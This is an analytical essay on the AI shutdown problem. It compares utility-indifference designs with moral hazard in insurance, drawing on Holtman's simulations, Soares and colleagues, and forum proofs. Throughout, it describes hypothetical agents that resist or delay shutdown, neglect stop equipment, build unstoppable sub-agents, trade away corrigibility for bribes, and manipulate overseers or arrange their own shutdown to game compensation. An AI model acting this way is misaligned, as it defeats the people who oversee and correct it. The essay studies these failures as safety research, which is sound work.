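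Carey and Everitt point out that utility indifference need not give an agent any incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown. An agent operating a crane has reason to maintain the ordinary brakes, because it can't do its job without them. But an emergency brake that works only on the stop signal may rust, and if it adds weight, the agent gains by removing it. A designer can reduce the problem by making shutdown depend on parts that the task also needs, though some of what a safe stop requires, such as a procedure for making dangerous materials safe, may have no other use.

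Sub-agents are the most troubling part of the switch, because the agent may have more of them the longer it works and the better it does. In Carey and Everitt's model, the agent's decision to obey is separate from the shutdown itself, so an agent can obey after it has already built things it cannot stop. If a stoppable machine and an unstoppable one are equally good for the task, the agent has no preference between them. If leaving out the signal receiver makes a machine cheaper or faster, the agent leaves it out. It also removes receivers from machines it already has if that would free some capacity. Any machine without a receiver can keep running after the original agent has stopped.

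### Care that costs nothing

Theorem 6 applies only when taking care reduces the agent's utility. If upkeep in the running example did not, both options would be worth 100 and the agent would be indifferent between them, like the fully insured owner whose building came with a lock. Its utility function would give it no reason to damage the switch or to preserve it.

A designer could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of care. If the agent valued two controllers equally, the rule would make it choose the one with an input for the stop signal. The rule would have no effect if the agent valued that controller even a thousandth of a unit less. Exact ties will be uncommon for an agent that counts every second of computing time, since even checking which controller has the input takes time.

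Real agents estimate values roughly, and might well treat a very small loss as zero. But the same imprecision could make them see a small advantage in removing the switch when there is none. When the true difference is close to zero, an agent's choice depends on the errors in its estimates, and the designer has no reason to expect those errors to favour safety.

### A reward function that the agent can lose

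Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that part of the problem comes from how Soares and colleagues model the agent. Their agent's utility function is what Holtman calls "Platonic", meaning that it lies outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. A real agent's goals are stored in a machine, and an accident, an attacker or the agent itself could change them. Holtman therefore puts the reward function inside the modelled world. The agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it expects to do worse if a successor with different goals takes over, and it has a motive to prevent this.

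Holtman studies such an agent in a simulated car factory, where the button is meant to stop the production of petrol cars, not shut down the whole factory. At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars while using its remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. A petrol car earns it 2 units before the press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent predicts the future perfectly, and if it doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. Without compensation, it uses any lobbying power it has to postpone the press. With compensation, it builds petrol cars for six steps, lets people press the button, and switches to electric cars.

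In one test, the compensated agent can rewrite part of its own reward function at the third step without losing any production. If the change would raise its reward for petrol cars after the button is pressed from −2 to 0.5, the agent has no preference, because electric cars would still earn more and its behaviour would stay the same. If the change would raise that reward to 1 or more, the agent refuses. Holtman proves that such an agent has an incentive to protect the reward function it will use after the press, as long as the button might be pressed.

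This seems to contradict Theorem 6, but the formula for the compensation explains it. Let V_N be what the agent could have earned if it had kept its old goals at the press, and V_S what it can earn after the press with its shutdown goals intact. The compensation is V_N − V_S. Now suppose that somebody has altered the shutdown goals, and that the altered agent's behaviour earns only V_S′ by the original standard. Its total after a press is

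V_S′ + (V_N − V_S) = V_N − (V_S − V_S′).

The agent bears the shortfall itself, because the compensation assumes the shutdown goals are intact. Holtman doesn't discuss insurance, but an insurer could do something similar by assessing every fire claim as if the sprinklers had been working. An owner who had removed them would have to pay for the extra damage.

The agent has no such motive to protect its equipment. A broken brake lowers what the agent actually earns after a press, but it also lowers V_S, since even an agent with intact goals would have to stop with a broken brake. The deduction shrinks by the same amount as the earnings, so the agent is again fully covered.

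In the running example, whether the agent does the upkeep depends on why a neglected stop would fail. If the brakes would seize up, the agent gets 99 with upkeep and 100 without, so it skips the upkeep. If its shutdown goals would become corrupted, the compensation after a press would be only 100 instead of 200. Neglect is then worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100 + 100) = 90, so the agent gives up 1 unit for upkeep and gets 99.

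### The price of protection

The agent has only a limited motive to protect its reward function, which Holtman measures with a bribe. Just before the third step, a visitor called the Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it will delete its own compensation function. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six. Once the compensation is gone, it lobbies for five steps in a row and delays the press from the end of the sixth step to the end of the ninth. It therefore gives up its corrigibility for at most six cars, though it normally builds ten in a single step. A fixed penalty for changing the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but a large enough bribe still works.

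The agent also anticipates the bribe. In some runs it starts lobbying before the Cat arrives, while it is still compensated, to leave its successor in the best position. If its lobbying power is strong enough, it spends its first two steps moving the button press earlier. Holtman accepts that no design is safe in every possible world, and gives the example of an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring.

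Other simulations confirm that the agent still neglects its equipment. In one, the agent will lose its ability to build electric cars at the tenth step unless it acts at the third step, which means building one fewer car. An uncompensated agent does this, but the compensated agent doesn't, so after the press it builds electric cars for three steps and then stands idle. It also declines an upgrade that would double its output of electric cars, even though it will build nothing else after the press. Yet it stops production at the sixth step to improve the petrol line, just before a press it knows is coming, and never uses the improvement. Holtman restores the motive to preserve equipment only by adding a separate penalty.

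The simulations give a similar result for sub-agents. The compensated agent is indifferent between building a second assembly line that obeys a stop signal and building an equally expensive one that doesn't. The signal takes one step to arrive, so an uncompensated agent sends it just before the button is pressed. If the compensated agent builds the stoppable line, it waits until after the press to send the signal, and the line makes another ten unwanted petrol cars.

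The button is no better protected. The agent is willing to disable it for a 1 per cent gain in that step's output, and leaves it alone if disabling it would mean a 1 per cent loss. Holtman proposes making tampering difficult. A remote centre could keep sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue, and the agent would treat a lack of messages as a button press. To defeat this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. This also deals with some neglect, since a broken signal path would now stop the agent instead of leaving it running. But the protection comes from the designer's work and gives the agent no reason to look after the button.

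Holtman claims to meet all the requirements that Soares and colleagues set, but the case for stoppable sub-agents depends partly on an assumption. Holtman expects an advanced agent to build sub-agents that it can stop and redirect for its own purposes, because it will often be unsure what it will need them for later. This is plausible for many machines, but less convincing for a simple machine with one permanent job. Even a machine that takes orders from its builder may have no way to receive them once the builder has shut down. Holtman also describes a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines. The reward function counts finished cars, so an engine plant that keeps running after the button press doesn't lower the reward, and none of the simulated designs has a reason to give it a stop function.

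The reply therefore works for one important part of the switch, the agent's shutdown goals. An agent that can lose these goals has a reason to protect them and pass them on to its successors. It still has no such reason to maintain the shutdown equipment, keep the overseer informed or pay extra for machines that can be stopped.

Holtman also suggests that society keep components with a built-in stop function cheaper than those without one, so that the agent would buy them for the sake of its task. In Theorem 6, the careful action would then have the higher task value, and the agent would choose it however small the difference. Someone other than the agent would have to pay to keep those components cheap.

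## Arranging to be shut down when things go badly

A compensated agent won't give up any task value to make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely, but it can gain by influencing the circumstances in which the button is pressed. Its compensation depends on what it expects to achieve if nobody presses the button, which is an average over the cases without a press. If the agent arranges a press whenever things go badly, only the good cases are left in the average, and the compensation rises. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

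### The coin and the arm

In one example, a coin toss is worth 10 units of task utility if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a tiny mechanical arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

By Theorem 4, the agent ranks these actions by their task value given no press. If it only watches, a press has nothing to do with the coin, so

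v_N(watch) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so

v_N(arm) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time and the task gains nothing. On tails, an agent that only watches ends up with 0, while an agent with an arm shuts down and receives enough compensation to bring its total to 10. The agent would build the arm even if doing so used up 4 units of task value, because 6 is still more than the 5 it expects from only watching.

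The trick works no matter how unlikely the good outcome is. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain 9 units and a one-in-a-million chance of 10. If it gambles and arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever it loses, the gamble is worth 10 to it, so it turns down the 9, even though it will almost certainly be shut down with nothing achieved. Soares and colleagues warn of such wild gambles, where the agent has itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

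The agent also has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed after good news. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the button would go unpressed only on tails, which is worth 0. Removing the arm would raise the value to 5.

This is harmless when the button press depends on a coin, but it may not be when it depends on people. The task utility may be flawed, and a result that scores highly on it may alarm the programmers. If they would respond by pressing the button, the agent has a reason to change them so that they don't, and it would then be working against the button in the situation the button is meant for.

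An agent that can't press its own shutdown button may commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment, so that someone else will press it. The forum post *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, which reprints parts of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an agent that terrifies its user after each setback in order to be shut down.

### The asteroid

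The Arbital article on utility indifference has a more dramatic example, which concerns a related rule with fixed weights. Under this rule, the agent maximises

0.75 × (task utility expected without a press) + 0.25 × (shutdown utility expected after a press).

The weights stay the same whatever the real chance that the button is pressed, which is meant to remove any reason for the agent to change that chance. Suppose that an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, which would be very bad for the task. The agent takes control of the button and commits itself to pressing it if, and only if, the asteroid hits. Every impact then falls in the part of the sum where the button is pressed, which has a weight of 0.25. The agent therefore acts as though it had cut the chance of an impact from 99 to 25 per cent, although the real chance has not changed. It could also buy a lottery ticket,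 commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

Under utility indifference, a compensated agent counts only the task's value if the button is not pressed, which amounts to a weight of 1. The same commitment would therefore lead it to plan as though the asteroid could not hit at all.

The Arbital article also considers a rule, due to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, that replaces the fixed weights with the true probability of a press. The agent looks for an action that is best given some probability of a press and also produces that probability. In the asteroid case, there may be no such action. If the agent starts from a 10 per cent chance of a press, arranging a press if the asteroid hits seems to cut the risk of an impact to 10 per cent. But that plan makes a press 99 per cent likely, and at 99 per cent it seems better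 to arrange a press only if the asteroid misses. That second plan makes a press 1 per cent likely, so arranging a press on impact looks best again.

### The over-insured owner

Insurers face a similar problem when they fix a payment before anyone knows what the goods are worth. Suppose a dealer buys a painting that is equally likely to be genuine, and worth $10,000, or a worthless copy. The insurer agrees to pay $5,000 if it is stolen. This is the painting's average value, so the dealer is fully insured on the day of signing. An expert then examines the painting. If it is genuine, the dealer is under-insured and has a reason to guard it. If it is a copy, the dealer would gain $5,000 from a theft and may be tempted to stage one. A dealer who stages a theft whenever the painting is a copy gets $7,500 on average from a painting worth $5,000 on average. Replacement-cost cover, which pays the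 price of a new item, can create the same temptation once the insured item has lost value.

The agent's compensation is easier to exploit than the dealer's policy. It resembles a policy that pays, for each stolen painting, the average value of the paintings not stolen. If the dealer makes every copy disappear, only genuine paintings remain, so the insurer pays $10,000 for each worthless copy.

An insurer can remove the temptation by paying what the stolen painting was worth, which for a copy is nothing. The insurer must then find out which paintings were copies, which the dealer has a strong incentive to hide.

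### Behaving as though a press were impossible

The agent's odd behaviour has a single source, which Theorem 13 of Armstrong and O'Rourke helps to isolate. This is their result that an agent disregards an unriggable event if it always receives the same reward, c, when the event happens. If p is the probability of the event and V is the reward that the agent expects when the event doesn't happen, then

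expected reward = p × c + (1 − p) × V.

If the agent can't influence p, its choices affect only V, so it picks the policy with the highest V.

The agent must be unable to influence p at any stage, whatever has happened so far. The arm breaks this condition because it makes a press certain after tails. An arm that pressed the button on tails and blocked it on heads would also break the condition, even if it left the overall chance of a press unchanged.

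When the condition holds, this kind of disbelief can be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply it to their concert robot, which can't influence whose age the human checks. If the robot receives rewards only for the people the human checks, it behaves as though the human checked everybody, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

Utility indifference also makes the agent plan as though an event it can influence will not happen, because the compensation keeps the total after a press equal to V. If the agent can arrange for a press whenever the coin lands tails, it plans as though the coin will never land tails.

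### Indifference against sensible betting

Even an agent that can't influence whether the button is pressed will bet badly if it ignores the chance of a press. The forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and is offered a bet that creates one paperclip if the button stays unpressed and destroys a million if it doesn't. The bet stays in a sealed container until long after the matter is settled, so it can't affect whether anyone presses the button. The compensated agent accepts the bet, however likely a press is.

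The post proves that any indifferent agent must have some weakness of this kind, because three reasonable conditions can't all hold:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions lead to the same probability of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected utility than another given a press, and also a higher one given no press, the agent prefers it, even if the other action makes the more valuable case likelier.
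- **No circular preferences.** The agent never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or goes round any longer circle.

The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can profit by betting on the winner, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. It places a bet by sending a courier to one of the countries. The courier is a persuasive pacifist who talks to the king of whichever country he visits, leaving that country with only a 10 per cent chance of winning. He charges 0.1 units to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

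| Action | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: go to Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| NS: go to Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| SS: go to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| SN: go to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

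NN and NS give Northland the same chance of winning, so by sane pure bets the agent must prefer NS to NN, because NS has the higher expected utility. SS beats NS by 0.1 whoever wins, so by weak indifference the agent must prefer SS to NS. By sane pure bets again, it must prefer SN to SS. But NN beats SN by 0.1 whoever wins, so it must also prefer NN to SN, and its preferences form a cycle. The same construction works for any utility function that values at least two outcomes differently.

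A commenter on the post translates the war into a shutdown problem. A victory for Northland represents the agent continuing to run. Sending the courier to Northland represents acting in a way that looks dangerous and will probably lead to a shutdown. A bet on Northland is a long-term investment, such as a factory, and a bet on Southland is cautious work that can stop at any time without much loss.

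A compensated agent looks only at the column in which it keeps running, so it ranks NN first and NS last. In the commenter's terms, it alarms its overseers and builds the factory anyway. Its expected utility is 0.1 by the designers' original measure, whereas interruptible work would have given 0.8.

A designer has to give up one of the three conditions. Allowing circular preferences is a poor choice, because the agent might pay a little for each of a series of trades that leaves it where it began. Without weak indifference, the agent would sometimes sacrifice something to change the chance of a press, which compensation was supposed to prevent. The remaining option is to give up sane pure bets, which utility indifference already violates.

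The same commenter gives another reason to drop the sane pure bets condition. Suppose an AI has the task of raising human intelligence. It can run careful studies in cooperation with people, or it can release a virus that makes people cleverer and makes them love the AI. Both plans leave almost no chance that anyone presses the shutdown button, and the virus works sooner. An agent that always met the condition would therefore prefer the virus, which makes such an agent dangerous.

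A designer could drop the condition altogether by forbidding the agent to gamble on its own shutdown, but that would also rule out almost any long project, since such a project is partly a bet that the agent will still be there to finish it. The post recommends looking for designs that break one of the conditions in limited ways, with known bounds on the losses.

Another commenter rejects indifference as a goal and thinks an agent should want to shut down whenever its users want it to. Someone points out in reply that if the agent would also rather keep running, it has a reason to change what its users want.

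### Holding the button still

Soares and colleagues thought that managing the news might be fixable. They compared it to evidential decision theory, in which an action is as good as the news that one has taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". In causal decision theory, only what an action brings about matters. Building the arm makes an unpressed button good news about the coin without making the coin land heads.

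A causal version of the agent would therefore calculate what would happen if something outside the situation held the button unpressed, whatever the arm did. The coin would still land tails half the time, so the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching, or slightly less if building it used any resources. Likewise, the asteroid would still have a 99 per cent chance of hitting.

How the designer uses this idea matters a lot. Soares and colleagues leave the details to later work, but the coin example is simple enough to check. Suppose the agent still uses the true odds of a press when it compares actions, and the designer changes only the compensation. The table shows three ways of setting the compensation.

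| Total that the agent receives after a press | Total after a press on tails | Value of watching | Value of building the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task value in the cases without a press | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Average task value with the button held unpressed | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| What the task would have been worth after that particular toss | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Using causal reasoning only to calculate the payment gives the agent the equivalent of the dealer's first policy, which paid the average value of a painting that might be a copy. The agent still gains if the button is pressed when the coin lands tails. The incentive to arrange this disappears if the payment reflects the actual toss, or if the agent holds fixed whether the button is pressed when it evaluates its actions, not just when it calculates the payment.

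*A shutdown problem proposal*, a 2024 forum post by John Wentworth, takes the second route. Its agent contains two evaluators that must agree on every plan, one of which holds the button unpressed while the other holds it pressed. In the comments, a reader tests this with a lottery that would bring the agent many paperclips and make it harder to shut down. The reader simplifies the problem to three equally likely cases:

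- Somebody presses the button, and both evaluators get 0.
- Nobody presses it, and both get 0.
- The agent gains control of the button, and the outcome is worth 6 to the task evaluator and −6 to the shutdown evaluator.

In the third case, the average task utility without a press is 3 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0 if it presses the button. Leaving the button alone also raises the average shutdown utility after a press from −3 to 0. The agent therefore seems to score better with both evaluators by controlling the button. The reply is that these are ordinary conditional averages. An evaluator that treats the button as fixed assumes the agent can't influence it, so such a plan doesn't improve its score. The reader agreed that the calculation had assumed an ordinary conditional.

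Causal reasoning doesn't stop the agent from making bad bets. Another commenter points out that Wentworth's agent would bet heavily that the state of the button has nothing to do with whether a human presses it, and would lose money to anyone who knew better. The reply accepts this and suggests adding a third evaluator that trades on the true odds, but leaves open whether this would bring back the motive to influence the button. The problem is hard to remove because, by the impossibility proof, an agent that is indifferent to the press must sometimes bet badly. A further commenter considers this a failure to solve the original problem, since the agent was supposed to remain fully capable and not act on false beliefs. The Arbital article similarly warns that an agent that ignores the real connection between the button and everything else may treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

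### The claim that the narrow problem is solved

In a comment on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, one reader argues that utility indifference with a known adjustment fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals without giving it a reason to control the switch. In the reader's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When somebody presses it, a device works out how long each journey would take from where Bob is and adjusts his reward to cover the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10.

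Bob can't profit from setbacks because the device bases the payment on the traffic at the moment of the press. Suppose a traffic jam adds 15 minutes to his journey to the bridge but doesn't affect the route to the cathedral. The cathedral is now 5 minutes closer than the bridge. A press would save him 5 minutes, but he would have to pay £5, so he has no reason to want one. If the device still paid him £10, a press after the jam would leave him £15 better off.

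This is the same remedy as the insurer paying what the painting was actually worth, and it depends on the same kind of information. If Bob learned of the jam before the device registered it, he could still gain £15 by getting somebody to press the button at once. The coin example is hard because the agent learns the result of the toss and the state of the button together, so compensation fixed beforehand can't reflect the toss. The reader suggests that an actuary who knew everything that had happened could solve this by settling Bob's payment afterwards.

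Another reader in the same discussion points to Wentworth's proposal as a different way to avoid the problem and asks what Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, would think of it. The reader who proposed the Bob example concedes that Bob would have no reason to prepare for either destination. If a slightly longer route passed close to both the bridge and the cathedral, he wouldn't accept even a second's delay to take it, because the device would compensate him for being badly placed.

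## What partial cover does to the care of insured people

When customers have no reason to take care, an insurer can make them bear part of each loss. A workshop owner who has to pay the first few hundred dollars of any theft once again has a reason to buy a lock, but also bears some of the risk that the insurance was meant to remove. The insurer has to weigh care against protection when deciding how much to leave uncovered.

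### Why the owner should bear some of the loss

*On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) distinguishes insurers that can observe their customers' care from insurers that can't. The first kind can reward care directly, while the second must rely mainly on the amount it pays after a loss. The paper uses a simple model in which the loss has a fixed size and care costs money.

The argument against full cover is that a small deductible does very little harm. Suppose insurers charge premiums that just cover their average payments. A deductible of d then lowers the premium by as much as it costs the owner on average, so the owner is worse off only because of the added risk. For small deductibles,

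cost of the added risk ≈ ½ × R × p × (1 − p) × d²,

where p is the probability of a theft and R measures how strongly the owner dislikes risk. If p is 4 per cent and R is 1/2,000, a $10 deductible is as bad for the owner as losing a tenth of a cent for certain, and a $100 deductible is as bad as losing about ten cents. The cost is tiny at first because it grows with the square of d. If the owner responds to each extra dollar of deductible with a little more care, the benefit grows roughly in proportion to d, so at first it is larger than the cost.

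Parra and Winter's result that full cover is never best holds for losses of any size. They also prove that some cover is always better than none. The first dollar of cover relieves an uninsured owner of some risk, and any resulting carelessness costs the insurer almost nothing because it pays for so little of the loss.

The proof that full cover is never best assumes that a slightly smaller indemnity produces slightly more care. That assumption is reasonable for a driver's attention, which can vary by degrees. But an owner either buys a lock or doesn't, and a small deductible may not change that decision.

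### The smallest deductible that buys a lock

The workshop example can also show how large the deductible has to be when the owner is risk-averse. As before, the lock costs $30 a year and lowers the chance of losing $1,000 worth of tools from 10 to 4 per cent. Suppose the owner has $2,000 in all, including the tools, and that the utility of wealth is its natural logarithm, ln. This is a standard way to represent risk aversion, since each further dollar lost lowers utility by more than the one before.

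Let A be the owner's wealth after paying the premium, c the cost of the lock and d the deductible. The owner compares

with the lock: 0.96 × ln(A − c) + 0.04 × ln(A − c − d)

without the lock: 0.90 × ln(A) + 0.10 × ln(A − d).

If the insurer expects the owner to buy the lock, it breaks even by charging 4 per cent of $1,000 − d, the amount it would pay after a theft. The owner's expected utility is then the same with or without the lock when the deductible is about $450. An owner who valued every dollar equally would need a deductible of $500. The risk-averse owner needs a smaller one because losing $450 at once hurts more than 450 times as much as losing a single dollar.

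With the $450 deductible, the premium is $22, and the owner is as well off as if they had $1,928 for certain. Full cover without a lock has a premium of $100 and leaves the owner with $1,900. If the insurer could see the lock and offer full cover on condition that the owner kept it, the owner would have $1,930. In this example, the insurer's inability to see the lock therefore costs the owner only about $2.

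A larger deductible would add risk without producing any more care. A slightly smaller one would be worse still. At $440, the owner doesn't buy the lock, so the insurer has to charge $56 to break even. The owner bears a risk that doesn't encourage care, and is as well off as if they had $1,895 for certain, which is less than under full cover. The best policy must therefore either have the smallest deductible that makes the owner buy the lock or provide full cover without a lock.

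The choice between them depends on the cost of the lock:

| Yearly cost of the lock | Smallest deductible that makes the owner buy it | Certain wealth that is as good as this policy | Wealth under full cover without a lock | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | about $160 | $1,950 | $1,900 | Deductible |
| $30 | about $450 | $1,928 | $1,900 | Deductible |
| $50 | about $700 | $1,904 | $1,900 | Deductible |
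| $55 | about $760 | $1,897 | $1,900 | Full cover |

When care is cheap, the insurer can cover most of the loss and the owner will still take care. As care becomes more expensive, the deductible has to rise, so the owner bears more risk. Once the lock costs about $53, full cover without the lock becomes the better policy.

A $55 lock prevents an average of $60 of theft losses a year, so it is worth having. But a deductible large enough to make the owner buy it would do more harm than the lock does good. Similarly, Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) argue that incomplete insurance doesn't by itself show that a whole market is inefficient, given how little insurers can observe.

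### Deductible or coinsurance

A deductible and a coinsurance share can leave the owner with the same amount to pay after a particular theft and still encourage different kinds of care. As long as the loss, L, is larger than the deductible, the owner's average uncovered loss is

p × d under a deductible

p × s × L under coinsurance,

where s is the share that the owner pays. The size of the loss doesn't appear in the first expression. Under a deductible, the owner therefore benefits from making thefts rarer, but doesn't benefit from making them smaller unless the loss falls below the deductible. Under coinsurance, the owner benefits from both.

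The steel cabinet from the earlier example costs $30 a year and reduces what thieves can take from $1,000 to $400. The table compares it with the lock for an owner who values every dollar equally and considers the two separately.

| | $600 deductible | 60 per cent coinsurance |
|---|---|---|
| Owner pays after a $1,000 theft | $600 | $600 |
| Owner pays after a $400 theft | $400 | $240 |
| Yearly benefit of the lock to the owner | $36 | $36 |
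| Yearly benefit of the cabinet to the owner | $20 | $36 |

The owner buys the lock under either policy, but the cabinet only under coinsurance. If the deductible were $400 or less, the cabinet would be worth nothing to the owner, who would pay the full deductible with or without it.

A deductible is nevertheless the best arrangement when care affects only the probability of a loss. The economist Bengt Holmström proved this in 1979, and Parra and Winter explain why. Suppose a thief is equally likely to take $1,000 or $5,000 worth of goods, and the owner's care doesn't affect which. Under 20 per cent coinsurance, the owner pays either $200 or $1,000, which averages $600. A $600 deductible gives the owner roughly the same motive to keep thieves out. Coinsurance adds risk over how much the thief takes, which serves no purpose because the owner can't influence the amount.

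The result reverses when care affects only the size of the loss. Homeowners can't prevent earthquakes, but they can reinforce their houses and buy cheaper furniture. The best policy in the model pays small losses in full and makes the owner share larger ones. Insurers don't sell policies like this. Parra and Winter read the result as a sign that deductibles are a poor choice when the insurer wants customers to limit the damage, not as a literal prediction. If care affects both the probability and the size of a loss, the best policy may combine a deductible with coinsurance above it.

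The more general principle behind these results is that the owner should pay most after the losses that care does most to prevent, which aren't always the largest. In an example from Parra and Winter, a loss can be 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. The probabilities of these losses are 10, 40, 10 and 40 per cent without care, and 40, 10, 40 and 10 per cent with care. A loss of 2 is therefore a stronger sign of carelessness than a loss of 3, so under the best policy the owner pays more after a loss of 2 than after a loss of 3. More often, a larger loss is at least as strong a sign of carelessness as a smaller one, so the amount the owner pays should never fall as the loss grows.

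### Evidence from patients

The best-known evidence on partial cover comes from medical insurance. Between 1974 and 1981, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment gave insurance to more than 5,800 people from about 2,000 households in six places in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned families to plans under which they paid between nothing and 95 per cent of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit. Random assignment ruled out adverse selection, because people who expected to be ill couldn't pick the more generous plans.

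Families who had to pay more used less medical care. The original researchers summarised the effect as an elasticity of −0.2, meaning that a 10 per cent increase in the price patients pay reduces medical spending by about 2 per cent. Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2013), in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, reanalysed the data and cautioned against using a single number. Once a family had reached its yearly limit on what it paid, further treatment was free. Someone who expected a long hospital stay had little reason to economise from the start, even in a plan with 95 per cent coinsurance, so the coinsurance rate was not the price that mattered to the patient. Aron-Dine and colleagues also examined whether the groups remained comparable, since families offered less generous plans were more likely to refuse or drop out.

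The spending results show how people use medical care once they need it. They don't show whether insured people take more risks with their health, so they are only indirect evidence about locks and careful driving.

Not all the extra spending is wasteful, either. Acquatella and Marone (2025), in *The Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard*, show that patients' freedom to change how much care they buy when insured can be part of what makes insurance useful. If the insurer pays a share of each bill, for example, sick people who buy more treatment also receive more money from the insurer. The policy can therefore move more resources from times of health to times of illness than it could if patients did not respond. A fully insured owner who stops locking the workshop saves money and effort but receives no comparable benefit.

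### Evidence from drivers

Car insurance provides more direct evidence on precaution, but few studies can randomise it, so adverse selection is harder to rule out.

Weisburd (2015), in *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts*, avoids this problem by using data from 2001 to 2008 from an insurance firm in Israel, where employers often provide car insurance as a benefit. The employer determines the cover, so the driver's own choice matters less. Employer cover reduced the driver's cost of an accident by an average of $235. Weisburd estimates that each $100 reduction raised the probability of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, or about a tenth of the average accident rate of 16.3 per cent. If the effect is proportional, the average $235 reduction raised the probability by about 4 percentage points.

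The estimate is reliable only if employers' decisions affect accidents solely through what drivers have to pay. It would be too high if, for example, jobs with car insurance also involved more driving that the analysis didn't account for. Insurance records also cover only the accidents that someone reports. A driver who has to pay less for a claim has more reason to report a scratched bumper, and the extra reports can look like careless driving.

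*Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data* (Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet, 2003) looks for moral hazard in the timing of claims. French insurers raise a driver's premium by 25 per cent after an at-fault accident and lower it by 5 per cent after a year without one. Because these changes are percentages, a second accident adds more to the premium than the first did. Drivers who respond to the cost should therefore drive more carefully after a claim and claim less often.

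Bad drivers complicate the test because they tend to have many accidents both before and after a claim. Abbring and colleagues therefore developed methods that separate a change in a driver's behaviour from lasting differences between drivers. They found no evidence of moral hazard in the French data.

The French result doesn't contradict Weisburd's, since the two studies test different incentives. The Israeli drivers had less to pay for an accident, while the French drivers faced a larger increase in future premiums. Drivers may give little thought to future premiums, or the effect may have been too small for the tests to detect. The Israeli estimate is the better guide to the effect of a deductible, and it suggests that the effect is moderate. Drivers who paid less for an accident had somewhat more accidents, but they were still far from taking no care.

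### Motives that insurance doesn't cover

In the basic model, a fully insured owner takes no care that requires money or effort. Real people usually take some, partly because insurance pays only money, while accidents also cause other kinds of harm. A driver with full cover for the car can still break a leg. Even after a theft without injury, the owner may spend a day with the police, fill in many forms and go a week without tools.

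Even if an insurer could pay more, it wouldn't necessarily remove these motives. Parra and Winter illustrate this with someone who enjoys only helicopter skiing and reading library books. A broken ankle would prevent the skiing and leave the skier with little use for money, because library books are free. The skier would be better off with more money while healthy and less after breaking an ankle. The best insurance provides money when it is most useful, so the insured person may still be much worse off after an accident and have good reason to avoid one.

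Utility indifference leaves no such gap because it compensates an agent in utility. The compensation covers every harm that the agent's utility function counts, and the agent has no reason to avoid any other harm. The agent is therefore more fully insured than a person with the most generous policy on the market.

Many people also take care because they don't want to hurt anyone else. Parra and Winter write that an ideal spouse treats the other's costs as their own, so "Love solves the moral hazard problem." A designer can write concern for bystanders into an agent's shutdown utility, but the compensation then offsets that concern too, as it did for the runaway machinery on the construction site.

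People also take care out of habit. Someone who has locked the door every night for years will probably keep doing so after buying insurance, without working out whether it is still worth the effort. An agent that chooses every action by its expected utility has no habits of this kind, although a real system might have some that its designers never intended.

Future premiums are the remaining motive for care. Parra and Winter show that, in the simplest case, a policy that runs for several years and charges more after each accident produces no more care than a series of one-year policies, because an insurer can give the customer the same incentive by leaving more of the current loss uncovered. Future premiums add a motive of their own when insurers are still learning which customers are good risks, since a driver who avoids an accident this year is more likely to look safe next year and pay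 less. The compensated agent pays no premium, so it lacks this motive too.

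## Partial compensation for shutdown

Insurers discourage carelessness by leaving customers to bear part of their losses, and a designer could do the same with an agent that is compensated for shutdown. But an insurer gains from any care the customer takes, while the designer wants the agent to maintain its emergency brakes without trying to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. The effect of partial compensation therefore depends on which part of the loss the agent bears.

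Soares and colleagues always compensate the agent in full. The algebra below isn't theirs. It comes from applying the insurance model to their agent.

### A deductible on the press

Suppose the designer pays the full compensation f(a) minus a fixed deductible, d. The agent ends up with v_N(a) if nobody presses the button and v_N(a) − d if somebody does, so

expected utility of a = v_N(a) − q × d.

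The shutdown utility, v_S(a), still doesn't appear. After a press, the agent loses d whether its machines halt safely or run out of control, so it can reduce its average loss only by making a press less likely.

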